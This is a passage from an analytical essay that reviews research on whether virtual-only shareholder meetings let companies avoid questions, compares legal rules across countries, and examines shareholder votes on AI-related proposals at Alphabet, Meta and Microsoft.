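The methods are associated with shorter exchanges. Companies that restricted questions to the ballot addressed 1.32 fewer questions, compared with an average of 1.77, and spent two minutes less on them. Companies that addressed a question from Chevedden or McRitchie addressed 3.24 more questions than those that ignored one. Schwartz-Ziv expresses this as a 183 percent difference. *VSMs*, a blog post for corporate lawyers (Ervine, 2026), admits that this figure "sounds wild". Part of the gap is automatic, because a meeting that addressed one of their questions must have addressed at least one. Still, the gap supports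 Schwartz-Ziv's point that a short question session doesn't prove that shareholders had nothing to ask.

### What changes online

The two formats differ most in who gets to speak. The table shows Schwartz-Ziv's figures for how often each practice occurred and how much the virtual-only format changed it. Her in-person group includes hybrid meetings, which are held in person and online at the same time.

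| Practice | In-person meetings | Virtual-only meetings | Difference after adjusting for company traits | Difference at companies that switched format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ask their own questions | 73% | 3% | 66.6 points lower | 69.4 points lower |
| Company takes only questions about the ballot | 6% | 11% | 2.9 points higher (weak evidence) | 4.3 points higher |
| Company announces exact vote counts | 36% | 21% | 9.0 points lower | 6.7 points lower (not statistically significant) |

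Schwartz-Ziv describes these differences as percentages, writing for instance that shareholders are "66.6% less likely" to present their own questions online, but they are percentage points. A fall from 73 percent to 3 percent is a relative drop of about 96 percent, so her wording understates her strongest finding. She calculates that the 4.3-point increase in ballot-only questioning is a relative increase of 36.4 percent, measured against the 11.8 percent of all the meetings that had such a restriction.

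Companies that dislike questions may prefer to meet online, so the format itself might not explain the difference. In 2020, however, the pandemic forced nearly all companies online, including those that had been content to meet in person. The last column therefore gives Schwartz-Ziv's comparison of companies' in-person meetings before Covid with the same companies' virtual-only meetings afterwards.

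This comparison removes fixed differences between companies but not changes over time. If companies everywhere became less open after 2020, it would wrongly attribute that change to the meeting format. Her appendix suggests that something like this happened with ballot-only questioning, which also became about 14 points more common at in-person meetings, more than enough to account for the 4.3 points. But a general change over time can't account for the change in who speaks, because in-person meetings held after the pandemic let shareholders ask their own questions only about 13 points less often than before, compared with a drop of 69.4 points at companies that moved online.

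The pandemic could also have left executives too busy to talk. In the 2021 version, Schwartz-Ziv checked this with only 18 companies, which had met online both before and after Covid began. They communicated with shareholders at least as much as before.

In that version, she also compared 125 companies' last in-person meetings with their first virtual-only ones. The number of questions addressed hardly changed, from 4.9 in person to 4.7 online, but the average time per question fell from 2.6 minutes to 2.0. On average, someone broke in to refine a question or an answer 0.89 times per question, and this happened 0.44 fewer times per question online.

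Losing these interruptions is probably worse for accountability than losing the half-minute. An executive can deflect almost any single question with a prepared sentence. In a room, the shareholder can point out that the sentence didn't answer the question, and hundreds of people will hear it. Schwartz-Ziv also points out, in a summary published by ECGI, a corporate governance research network, that the company at an in-person meeting doesn't know in advance what each person in the queue will ask.

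Of the 60 companies to which Chevedden and McRitchie managed to submit questions in 2020, 22 used what Schwartz-Ziv calls a tactic for evading them. An eBay representative said there were no further questions, although the company had ignored six of the pair's eight. International Paper set aside up to 15 minutes for questions, but spent one minute on two answers and ignored seven of the pair's nine questions. AT&T promised to "answer every one of your questions that have been submitted" but never published any answers, although a representative later offered to reply to Schwartz-Ziv privately. Eastman Chemical wanted questions a week ahead. Other companies did not reveal until the meeting that they would take questions only about the ballot.

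eBay had a defence. It said that its rules may allow it to answer one question per shareholder and that it had received "numerous questions from a single shareholder", according to Shareholder Forum's *Shareholders Feel Muted as Companies Switch to Virtual Annual* (2020). A limit of that kind is reasonable when many people are waiting. It would have been easy to say so at the meeting, however, and the announcement that no questions remained was still untrue.

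The technology doesn't require any of this. In 2020, Axon Enterprise, which makes Tasers, let anyone submit questions on a web page where everybody could read them and vote for their favorites. General Motors ran out of time at its meeting and later posted a seven-page document with the remaining answers, including twelve to questions from Chevedden and McRitchie.

### Share prices and trading after meetings

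A shorter meeting might just be more efficient, so Schwartz-Ziv looked at whether investors seemed to learn less from virtual-only meetings. Her main measure is the absolute abnormal return, the size of a share's daily price move, up or down, after subtracting the movement of the whole market. Important news should make it larger. She also examined the number of shares traded and the number of tweets about the company, usually over the 30 days before and after each meeting.

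Price movements, trading volume and tweets were all lower after virtual-only meetings. In her S&P 500 data, the typical daily price move fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to in-person meetings. The gap was much smaller, at 0.058 points, when she looked only at the days after each meeting and compared each company with itself. Daily trading fell by about 224,000 shares relative to in-person meetings, and tweets fell by 2.59 a day from an average of 16.

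She reports that trading volume was 23.6 to 59.8 percent lower after virtual-only meetings, but this looks like a mistake. The percentages come from coefficients of −0.2364 and −0.5982 in regressions on the number of shares traded divided by the number in existence. If she had used the logarithm of that ratio, a coefficient of −0.60 would mean a fall of roughly 45 percent. She used the ratio itself, so the coefficient means that the ratio fell by 0.60 in whatever unit she measured it. The −0.2364 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Trading seems to have declined, but these figures aren't enough to calculate the percentage.

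Schwartz-Ziv follows a theory that prices move when investors learn something new, and that investors trade heavily when they disagree about what it means. Small price moves and light trading after a virtual-only meeting therefore suggest to her that investors learned little and found little to disagree about. When companies addressed more questions, prices moved more, while trading and tweets declined. She takes this to mean that investors learned something and largely agreed about it. The price effect is tiny, since each extra question went with a daily move that was 0.01 percentage points larger, according to her table, although she writes 0.1 percent in the text.

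Light trading is thus a bad sign in one case and a good sign in the other. This is consistent with the theory, because prices move differently in the two cases, but it makes volume alone weak evidence. In the 2021 version, Schwartz-Ziv found that unusually heavy trading followed longer question sessions at virtual-only meetings, and she took that as a sign that investors were using the answers. The result has since reversed, but the conclusion that the answers matter to investors has not changed.

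Share prices swung wildly in March 2020 and calmed down over the following months, just as companies were holding their first virtual-only meetings. Price moves and trading would therefore have been lower after many of those meetings than before them, even if nobody had attended. The 0.058-point estimate partly accounts for the stage of the pandemic, which may be one reason it is so much smaller than 0.2.

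Even a reliable result would concern only information that moves share prices. A frank answer about an unfinished safety test could matter a great deal to the public but barely affect the share price.

### What active investors think, and which questions companies avoid

Between 2022 and 2024, Schwartz-Ziv also sent a questionnaire to members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of more than 300 institutional investors that includes pension funds, unions and religious orders. She reports 51 responses, although her yearly figures add up to 54. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents gave an average of 9.25 when asked whether virtual-only meetings make it easier for companies to avoid critical questions, and about 8.3 when asked whether companies had in fact avoided such questions. They were much less sure that online meetings were more efficient, giving an average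 of 4.61.

In 2024 she asked whether companies avoid critical questions when shareholders vote against management, on a scale from 1 (yes) to 10 (no). The average was 7.31, which is closer to no, but she reports it as agreement. She may well be right, because that year's respondents gave 9.23 to a very similar statement on a scale that ran the other way, so some of them probably misread the scale. The respondents also don't represent investors in general. The coalition's members file proposals and press companies on social issues, so they are more likely than most investors to have had a question ignored.

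Companies often avoided questions about the meeting itself. Chevedden and McRitchie often sent the same question to many companies, which let Schwartz-Ziv sort 716 of their questions into 20 subjects. Companies addressed only 13 percent of questions about how many questions shareholders had submitted, 22 percent of those about vote results, and 31 percent of those about how many shareholders were attending. (She writes 28 percent for attendance in the text, but her table lists that figure for questions about operations.) They addressed 79 percent of questions about acquisitions and 56 percent of those about financial performance.

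Schwartz-Ziv concludes that companies are least open about shareholders' own involvement and criticism. If so, they are withholding the numbers an outsider would need to see how much they are ignoring. There are also more innocent explanations. The vote counts would be public within days, and a chair with five minutes left might reasonably think investors would rather hear about an acquisition than about attendance. Some of the categories are also very small, and the 13 percent represents three questions out of 23.

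No category of question covers product safety. The closest is employees and Covid-19, which included questions about how many workers had caught the disease. Companies addressed 31 percent of the 102 questions in this category, a lower rate than for other questions at the same meetings, though the difference is only weakly significant. American Tower and Lowe's both ignored the question about infections. A question about how many times a model had failed a safety test would be similar, because the company has the number and might prefer not to disclose it.

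### Two questioners in an unusual year

The evidence on ignored questions comes from only two people. In the 2020 season, they submitted more than six questions per meeting where they were able to submit any, while the average meeting received about four in total. A company that wanted to spread its answers among several shareholders would have had to ignore most of theirs. This probably explains some of the low response rate, but not why companies with unhappier shareholders answered less.

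Companies were not singling the two men out, because they usually did not know who was asking. Schwartz-Ziv estimates that the pair were anonymous for about 95 percent of their questions, and her results barely changed when she left out the 20 for which they had recorded giving their names. Other shareholders also take the two men seriously. Their shareholder proposals won 38 to 39 percent of votes between 2016 and 2020, compared with 29 percent for other shareholders' proposals.

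Justin Danhof, an activist with very different politics, had a similar experience. His conservative think tank buys a few shares in companies so that he can question their executives. DiNapoli and Kerber reported for Reuters in 2020 that he got an answer at 13 of 27 virtual meetings that year, or 48 percent. Chevedden and McRitchie got at least one answer 61 percent of the time, no doubt partly because they asked so many questions.

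A bigger limitation is that the record of ignored questions ends in June 2021, when many companies had held only one or two meetings online. Practices may have improved since. In Schwartz-Ziv's transcripts, companies addressed an average of 1.6 questions per virtual-only meeting during the pandemic and 3.6 afterwards, about as many as at in-person meetings, though the later sample is much smaller and may contain different kinds of companies. Companies still spent less time on questions online, about five minutes compared with ten in person.

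Shareholders have continued to complain. In RealClearMarkets' *Are CVS, Mondelez and McDonald's Silencing Shareholders?* (2025), one wrote that many fellow investors now consider it a waste of time to submit questions online because companies so routinely ignore them or water them down. The writer admitted that user error could have caused some of the trouble. Neither the article nor the questionnaire shows how many questions companies ignore today. Schwartz-Ziv wants companies to publish every question they receive and how they choose among them, which would show how many they ignore at little expense to them.

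Finally, most companies that moved their meetings online in 2020 because of the pandemic were still holding them online in 2023, when they had a choice. Companies that wanted to avoid questions may have been more likely to stay online. Schwartz-Ziv found that companies were 1 percentage point more likely to hold a virtual-only meeting for each additional shareholder proposal, but *Virtual Shareholder Meetings* (Brochet, Chychyla and Ferri, 2024) found no sign that companies choose the format to escape scrutiny.

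## Why companies choose virtual meetings and which rules protect questioning

Meeting online gives a company more control over questions, but companies may have gone online for other reasons. In 2018 the Arizona utility Pinnacle West told shareholders that each of its last five in-person meetings had drawn only about 30 of them, and that a virtual meeting would let all of them take part wherever they lived. Brochet, Chychyla and Ferri quote that explanation in *Virtual Shareholder Meetings*, and much of what they found is consistent with it.

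### Companies that went online before Covid

The three accounting scholars searched proxy statements for virtual-only and hybrid meetings between 2000, when Delaware first allowed them, and February 2020. They found 1,432 such meetings at 426 companies, all of which had chosen the format freely.

Brochet and colleagues compared 911 of the virtual-only meetings with in-person meetings at companies of similar size. They found that companies with poor share returns, hostile press coverage, securities lawsuits or a contentious ballot were no more likely than others to go online, though they would be expected to be if the aim were to avoid scrutiny. The companies that went online were more often technology firms, and they tended to publish more forecasts and appear at more investor conferences.

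Investors didn't seem alarmed either. On average, share prices showed no significant reaction when a company announced a virtual meeting, though they fell at companies that few analysts followed. This is a weak test of investors' views on virtual meetings, because the proxy statement that announces the format also discloses executive pay and board nominees, which could also have affected prices.

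A bigger limitation is that evidence from the early adopters may not apply to companies that stay online today. Before 2020, a virtual-only meeting was unusual enough to provoke a protest. When General Motors chose one in 2019, Chevedden wrote a public letter complaining that it was easier to explain "epic recalls" to a microphone than to a live audience. Companies whose shareholders were already angry therefore had good reason to avoid the format.

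The early virtual meetings lasted 15.7 minutes on average, compared with 34 minutes for in-person meetings at companies of similar size. Shareholders asked questions at 22 percent of the virtual meetings, compared with 40 percent of the in-person ones, and managers were much less likely to give a business update. Among meetings with at least one question, however, the two formats had about the same number of questions. Brochet and colleagues think these companies saw the meeting as a compliance exercise and wanted to get through it cheaply. That motive is more innocent than avoiding questions, but it still leaves shareholders with little explanation.

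The pandemic then forced other companies online. Brochet and colleagues compared 145 companies that switched in 2020 with 129 that had already been online in 2019, since any general effect of the pandemic would appear in both groups. The switch shortened meetings but did not reduce the number of questions or make a meeting without questions more likely. (Their conclusion mentions a lower likelihood of questions in both groups, which contradicts this result.) The early virtual meetings were therefore probably quiet because of the kind of company that chose them rather than the technology.

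### Harsher questions and the case against filtering

Shareholders' questions were markedly more negative at virtual meetings, both at the early adopters and at the companies that Covid forced online. Brochet and colleagues measured tone by counting positive and negative words. They argue that companies filtering out hostile questions would not read out harsher ones. They also found that the last question was about as negative as the first, so companies did not seem to be taking friendly questions first and then running out of time. Executives' answers were no shorter or vaguer than at in-person meetings.

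This is real evidence against heavy filtering, but it doesn't rule filtering out, because the transcripts contain only the questions companies chose to read. Suppose half of the questions at an in-person meeting are hostile, while at an online meeting, where people can stay anonymous, eight of ten are. If the company discards four of those eight, four of the remaining six questions are still hostile, so the online meeting sounds harsher even though the company ignored half of its critics. Politeness could also explain some of the difference, since people at a microphone often begin by thanking the board and people typing may not bother.

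Brochet and colleagues also argue from two averages, but these don't show that companies addressed nearly every question. Broadridge reported that shareholders submitted an average of four questions per virtual meeting in 2020, while the companies with transcripts addressed an average of 4.8. A company can't address more questions than it receives, so the two averages must come from different kinds of meetings. Transcripts exist mainly for large companies, which also attract more shareholder proposals. According to industry data that Schwartz-Ziv cites, shareholders submitted an average of 19 questions to virtual meetings with a shareholder proposal on the ballot and only two to those without one. The companies with transcripts may well have received far more than four questions per meeting.

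They make a better point about Chevedden and McRitchie's low response rate. Companies often limit each shareholder to one or two questions, and they can apply the limit even to shareholders whose names they don't know, because the platform gives each one an ID. Broadridge could settle the matter because it knows how many questions each company received, but its client confidentiality agreements prevent it from sharing those numbers.

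### Politics and the return to meeting in person

Li and Yermack studied the annual meetings of S&P 1500 companies from January 2018 to May 2024 and found that politics had a large influence on whether companies met online or in person. They measured chief executives' politics by their donations and the politics of each headquarters by its county's presidential vote. Companies with Republican chief executives were less likely to go online during the pandemic and much more likely to return to in-person meetings afterwards. Companies based in Republican areas also met in person more often. The number of shareholder proposals and the vote on executive pay had much less influence.

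Some companies had a more practical reason to return to in-person meetings. According to Governance Intelligence, Computershare, which runs shareholder meetings, found that its American clients went back especially when they had consumer goods, trucks or farming equipment to show.

Li and Yermack also checked whether companies were using virtual meetings to hide bad news. If they were, their shares should have done worse when they announced earnings over the following year, but the shares did not. This test can only detect bad news that affects profits soon, so it could easily miss an AI developer that avoided a question about a failed safety test.

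The three studies differ in what they measured and when, as well as in what they found.

| | Brochet and colleagues | Li and Yermack | Schwartz-Ziv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the choice of format | Voluntary adopters, 2000 to February 2020 | S&P 1500 companies, 2018 to May 2024 | S&P 500 companies, 2018 to 2023 |
| Do companies go online to avoid scrutiny? | No sign of it | Signs of conflict matter much less than politics | To a small extent: more shareholder proposals, more virtual meetings |
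| Market measure | Price moves and trading on the day of the meeting | Share returns around later earnings announcements | Price moves, trading and tweets over about 30 days before and after |
| Market result | No decline, and larger price moves in one comparison | No worse after virtual meetings | Smaller price moves and less trading after virtual meetings |

The disagreement about why companies choose virtual meetings is smaller than it looks. Schwartz-Ziv reports that Wong and Chen (2026) also found a link between shareholder proposals and virtual-only meetings, but she estimates that each proposal is associated with only a 1 percentage point increase in the likelihood of a virtual-only meeting. She estimates that companies were about 64 points more likely to meet online after the pandemic than before it. Five extra proposals would add only 5 points, so avoiding scrutiny can't explain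 most of the change. Motive also matters less than what companies do once they are online, because a company that goes online to save money may later discover how easy it is to skip a question.

The disagreement about share prices is harder to resolve. Brochet and colleagues found that prices moved about 0.2 percentage points more at virtual meetings than at in-person ones, but only when they left out in-person meetings with a live webcast. Schwartz-Ziv objects that news from a meeting takes days to spread, partly because the exact vote counts often come out later. She also compared companies with virtual and in-person meetings on random days before the meetings and found differences similar to those on the meeting day, which suggests that a one-day comparison may pick up something other than the meeting. But her own analysis uses a longer window, which also takes in weeks of unrelated news.

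In both studies, virtual meetings are shorter and spend less time on questions. When Schwartz-Ziv matched similar companies in her latest version, the average was 4.5 questions in person and 4.0 online, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the time spent on questions fell from 10.8 minutes to 6.9. Brochet and colleagues attribute the lost time to typed questions being shorter, at about 60 words instead of 92. At normal speaking speed, that saves roughly 13 seconds per question. Schwartz-Ziv's earlier comparison of companies that switched format found a loss of 36 seconds per question, so shorter questions might explain about a third of it. Not having to wait for a microphone and the loss of follow-up questions could explain some of the rest.

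### Who gains from online access

The best argument for virtual meetings is that most shareholders will never travel to an in-person one. The law article *Virtual Annual Meetings* argues that the annual meeting was once a lively forum for shareholder democracy, declined over decades into a formality, and could recover with better technology. Some evidence supports this. The study *Can online annual general meetings increase shareholders' participation in corporate governance?* found that online meetings significantly increased participation, especially by minority shareholders.

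There is less evidence from the United States. Many companies report large increases in attendance after moving their meetings online, but Brochet and colleagues could find no attendance data for a large sample. They cite Broadridge figures showing that the average number of questions submitted during a meeting rose from four in 2020 to seven in 2021. Attendance has little effect on the result of the vote, because shareholders cast very few votes during virtual meetings.

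Small shareholders who live far away or can't take a day off work gain the most from virtual meetings. But small shareholders also have the most to lose if companies ignore their questions. Sisson, Brejdak and Tewari point out in *Can You Hear Me Now?* that large investors can meet directors privately, while for many individuals the annual meeting is the main chance to question the board. All three work for the International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), which represents institutional investors. Brochet and colleagues suspect that some local regulars stopped attending when meetings went online because typing a question is less satisfying than asking it in front of the board.

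Online meetings can also make voting harder for large investors. In 2023, the investment firm PrimeStone opposed two candidates for the board of the German chemicals distributor Brenntag. Each fund needed its own login to the virtual meeting, and some investors had to vote separately for as many as 20 mandates. Previously, one representative could vote all of an investor's shares. PrimeStone still persuaded more than 37 percent of voters to oppose the candidates.

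Although virtual meetings have drawn larger audiences, neither the companies that adopted them early nor those that Covid forced online gave fuller business updates than before. American Banker's *Shareholders lament the rise of virtual annual meetings* describes a bank's meeting that ended after one question, which was about the profits the bank might make from AI.

A hybrid meeting keeps the wider access of a virtual one and lets people ask questions in the room, but it costs more. Early adopters reported that a virtual meeting cost a tenth as much to stage as an in-person one. Sisson and colleagues reply that a virtual meeting with secure voting, technical support and proper handling of questions would not necessarily be cheap. Cost may be a fair objection for a small company, but renting a hall once a year is a trivial expense for an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

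### What American law requires

The state where a company is incorporated sets the rules for its meetings, and Delaware is the most popular choice. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* (2024), the board can decide on its own to hold a shareholder meeting only online. The company must take reasonable steps to verify who is a shareholder, keep a record of votes, and give shareholders "a reasonable opportunity to participate in the meeting and to vote". This includes being able to read or hear the proceedings more or less as they happen. The section does not mention questions, so a company could argue that it has complied without taking any. Companies on Nasdaq must also let shareholders discuss company affairs with management, but that rule sets no minimum amount of discussion.

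Other states were stricter before the pandemic. In April 2020, 30 states allowed virtual-only meetings, and most of the rest required a physical meeting that shareholders could also join online. Some have since relaxed their rules, including New York, which permanently allowed virtual meetings in November 2021 (Grannis and Odell, 2021, *Virtual Shareholder Meetings now Permanently Permitted in NY*).

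California now allows a virtual-only meeting if it has a live audiovisual feed throughout, under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2908* (2024). Otherwise, a company can hold one only in an emergency or with the consent of every shareholder. The feed would improve on most virtual meetings, since 97 percent of those in 2019 were audio-only, but it still wouldn't show viewers which questions the company had received.

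The D.C. Code has a more useful rule. It requires that people attending remotely have an opportunity to communicate with the other shareholders taking part. If Delaware required the same, shareholders could tell one another which questions the company was ignoring.

### Countries with a duty to take or answer questions

The mandatory question sessions in Germany, Australia and Belgium don't all give shareholders the same rights. In Australia, section 250S of the Corporations Act requires the chair to give shareholders as a whole a reasonable opportunity to ask about the company's management, but it does not guarantee an answer to each question.

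German law goes further by requiring managers to answer a shareholder's question if the information is needed to judge an agenda item. A shareholder who gets no answer can go to court. The agenda normally includes a vote on whether to approve the managers' conduct over the past year, which makes a wide range of questions relevant. Belgian directors must also answer questions about the agenda or their annual report. In both countries, the company may refuse if the answer would harm it.

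In Germany, the teacher would therefore have a much better chance of learning why the company released its model before its staff finished testing it. The company would need a legal reason not to answer, and it might have one, because it could say that detailed test results would help competitors or expose it to attack. A court could review that claim, but probably long after the release.

It is unclear how much these duties improve answers in practice. Schwartz-Ziv and Brochet and colleagues studied American companies, so their findings can't show whether shareholders elsewhere get more replies. In Australia, where companies have a duty to take questions, investors still strongly criticized the software company WiseTech for holding a virtual-only meeting in 2024. After a year of board resignations and a regulator's investigation into alleged share trading, WiseTech held a hybrid meeting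 in 2025, where shareholders put pointed questions to directors in person and online. About 49 percent of votes went against the company's pay report. Sisson and colleagues credit the hybrid format with restoring accountability, but shareholders would probably have been angry in any format after such a year.

### Investors' resistance to virtual-only meetings

Investor groups mostly want hybrid meetings. The ICGN would restrict virtual-only meetings to emergencies and require a supermajority of shareholders to approve them for a limited time. The Canadian Coalition for Good Governance also strongly recommends against them.

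Firms that advise investors on voting have been more measured. ISS, one of the two largest, acknowledges that a virtual meeting lets shareholders submit several questions and attend only the parts that interest them, but notes that a hybrid meeting could do the same at a higher cost. According to Recorder News, the other, Glass Lewis, mentioned in its 2024 guidelines the criticism that virtual meetings could make boards less accountable.

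Shareholders in several countries have used their votes to resist virtual meetings. In 2025 Siemens asked to keep holding them and won about 71 percent of the vote, just short of the 75 percent it needed. A similar proposal at the oil company bp won only 47 percent in 2026. In Canada, shareholders filed 18 proposals for hybrid meetings in 2024 and 2025, and eight of them passed. American shareholders have less say, because Delaware law lets the board decide unless the company's charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

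Governments have also set rules on meeting formats. Malaysia has required listed companies to hold physical or hybrid meetings since March 2025, and South Korea will require hybrid meetings at large listed companies from January 2027. A Dutch law approved in June 2026 allows fully digital meetings for some purposes but not for a listed company's annual meeting, according to Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 1* (2026). Italy has moved the other way with an April 2026 reform that could make it easier to hold "closed-door" meetings, which shareholders can't attend even online. Most companies there already hold their meetings this way.

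The use of online-only meetings has barely changed in the United States. Glass Lewis found that about 77 percent of the largest American companies met only online in 2026, compared with about 39 percent of large Canadian ones. In Germany, the share among the biggest companies fell from two-thirds to less than half in one year.

### Making ignored questions visible

A company could meet online and still show shareholders how it treats their questions. The simplest remedy is Schwartz-Ziv's proposal to publish every question, which would also let outsiders see which subjects the company avoided. Repeated questions could be printed once with a count. Axon's public question page showed that publishing questions is possible, and General Motors answered leftover questions in writing, which addressed the usual excuse that time ran out.

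Schwartz-Ziv also wants companies to publish recordings and disclose how many shareholders attended. Tesla put videos of its 2019 and 2020 meetings on YouTube, and by February 2021 they had about 0.5 million and 3.2 million views, respectively. Recordings let the public hear the answers, but they don't include questions that nobody read out.

Letting shareholders ask their questions aloud would prevent companies from softening the wording. Companies already use the technology this requires. Shareholders who have submitted a proposal usually present it to a virtual meeting by telephone, with an operator managing the call, and companies take analysts' questions in much the same way when they announce earnings. Only a few companies have let ordinary shareholders ask questions like this.

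Live questions are most useful if the shareholder can respond to the answer. Since 2022, German law has given shareholders at virtual meetings the right to speak by video and ask follow-up questions about the managers' answers. These rights evidently haven't satisfied everyone, since more than a quarter of the votes at Siemens still went against virtual meetings.

Companies could also let an independent moderator, rather than the executives who have to answer, choose the questions. A company that hired its own moderator could replace one who was too tough, so it would be safer to let shareholders approve the appointment. The moderator could read the teacher's question aloud word for word and repeat it if the chair changed the subject, but could not force the chair to answer.

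## What shareholders can ask and decide at listed AI developers

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all hold their annual meetings online, and shareholders at all three have put proposals about AI on the ballot. Most of these are requests for a report, for example on training data or misinformation. At the latest meetings, shareholders did not vote on any request for a company to test, contain or delay a model. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to defeat any proposal they dislike. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, most shareholders may be unable to put a proposal on the ballot.

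### Questions at the latest meetings

Meta held its annual shareholder meeting on 27 May 2026 by live audio webcast, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Shareholders could submit questions before or during the meeting, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), and proponents of the shareholder proposals spoke about AI data use, child safety and other concerns. After the vote, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, explained how the company hopes to make money from AI. He and the chief financial officer, Susan Li, answered questions.

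Barchart, a financial news site, reported answers about a possible stock split, dividends, share buybacks, profit margins, spending on virtual reality and smart glasses, and whether Meta might sell cloud computing, but none about safety. Some answers were precise. Li said, for example, that Meta could still spend $25 billion on buybacks but had bought no shares for two quarters because AI investment came first. So executives can answer precisely online when they want to. Barchart's report is machine-written and may have missed an exchange about safety, and outsiders can't tell which questions, if any, Meta skipped.

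Microsoft held its latest annual meeting on 5 December 2025, and its *Annual Meeting* page lists the next one, which will be virtual, for 8 December 2026. At the 2025 meeting, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that technology companies would not be the ones to decide at what age children should use AI in schools, and he compared the issue to the long debate about smartphones, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. His view of public policy is reasonable, but it didn't explain any of Microsoft's own decisions.

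Microsoft told the meeting that all six shareholder proposals had failed but did not give the vote counts. Withholding them is one of the four methods Schwartz-Ziv lists for limiting shareholders' voice. GeekWire reported that a filing the following Monday showed two human rights proposals had each won more than a quarter of the votes. Meta disclosed more at its meeting, announcing approximate percentages before the question session.

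Alphabet held its shareholder meeting online on 5 June 2026, saying this would give everyone the same experience wherever they were (Alphabet, 2026). It invited holders of Class A and Class B shares to take part and vote. Class C shares, which make up 45 percent of the total and include all the shares Alphabet grants to employees, carry no vote.

SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026, after the spring season when most American companies hold their shareholder meetings, so its rules are a better guide than its record to what its shareholders can ask and decide.

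### How Alphabet dealt with a proposal on AI oversight

The proposal closest to safety decisions was filed at Alphabet in 2026. SHARE, a Canadian organization that acts for investors, filed it on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. The proposal asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee. A charter lists the subjects a committee must cover, so the change would have given the directors on that committee a standing duty to oversee AI.

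Alphabet's board opposed the proposal. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis based on the company's filings, the board replied that its members already had technical depth and that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The analysis lists the same three members for the new committee and the audit committee: Roger Ferguson, who chairs both, Martin Chávez and Robin Washington. The new committee met once in 2025, and the audit committee met thirteen times.

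At the meeting, 461 million votes were in favor and 11.863 billion were against. That is 3.7 percent support, or about 11.5 percent excluding the Class B votes, which insiders hold. Alphabet did not have to do anything further.

The analysis counts this proposal as the only one that led the company to act, because Alphabet created the committee before the vote. But proposals for a June meeting usually arrive late in the previous year, so the committee may well have existed before the proposal did. Alphabet had also agreed in 2025 to create a committee of this kind as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust. The church's pension plan got a written reply and a public vote, but there is no good evidence that it got anything else.

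### What the AI proposals asked for

The table shows the main proposals on AI and related risks from the latest meetings. The Alphabet figures come from the same analysis, and the Meta figures come from *Meta AGM Results*, a post by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov. The first Microsoft figure comes from *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in the database of PRI, an investor network. The second comes from *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supports the proposal.

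| Meeting | Request | Support | Estimated support without the controlling votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
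| Meta, 2026 | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on AI bias against religious or political views | 0.7% | No controlling shareholder |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on human rights checks, including misuse of AI by customers | Over 26% | No controlling shareholder |

All three boards opposed every shareholder proposal. Alphabet usually replied that it already dealt with the subject. For instance, it said that its AI Principles reduced the risk of misinformation and that its existing frameworks gave comprehensive oversight of training data. Those claims may be true, but the shareholders asking for a report wanted a way to check them.

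Even a successful proposal might not have revealed much. In their 2025 data proposal, shareholders asked Microsoft to report on risks to the company and to public welfare, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*. The proposal let Microsoft omit proprietary or legally privileged information. Proponents include such wording to make a request look reasonable, but a company could use it to withhold safety test results.

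The proposals came from across the political spectrum. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, filed the training data proposal that won more support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet. Church investors and small ethical funds filed many of the others. An earlier proposal at Alphabet, for an independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights, won 14.3 percent of the vote in 2025, according to PRI.

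AI has partly replaced climate change as the main subject of these proposals. Only two of the year's four AI proposals won more support than the climate proposal, according to figures in the Alphabet analysis, which wrongly concludes that all four did. The climate proposal won 7.3 percent, more than the AI proposals on board oversight and water use. The water proposal won 1.5 percent.

### Removing the founders' votes

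A controlling shareholder can make a proposal look much less popular than it is among other shareholders. If the controller casts a fraction c of the votes, all against the proposal, the other shareholders cast the remaining 1 − c and provide all of its support. A proposal with total support s therefore has support of s/(1 − c) among them.

The shareholder proposal on AI data use at Meta received 503.7 million votes in favor and 4,446.9 million against, or 10.2 percent support. Zuckerberg controlled 3,418.9 million votes, 69.1 percent of those cast for or against. If he cast them all against the proposal, about 33 percent of the remaining votes supported it.

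This calculation assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his votes against the proposal, which Meta's vote counts make nearly certain. Shares with ten votes each accounted for 3,423 million of the votes present, and Zuckerberg holds almost all of those shares. Only 504 million votes were in favor and 18 million were abstentions, so almost all of his votes must have been against the proposal.

The estimate for Alphabet is less certain because the company doesn't publish results by share class. The analysis assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. Class B shares carry 58.9 percent of all votes, but they accounted for about 67.6 percent of the votes counted because some Class A holders didn't vote. The correct value for c is the share of votes counted, 67.6 percent. Using 58.9 percent would reduce estimated outside support for the training data proposal from 37.6 to 29.7 percent. Removing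 only the votes of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would put support among the remaining shareholders at about 31 percent, assuming both men voted all their shares against the proposal.

Shareholders at Meta have asked the company to publish voting results by share class, which would make such estimates unnecessary. The proposal won 17.1 percent of the vote in 2025, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, and 20.1 percent in 2026. Without Zuckerberg's votes, it would have passed in 2026 with about 65 percent.

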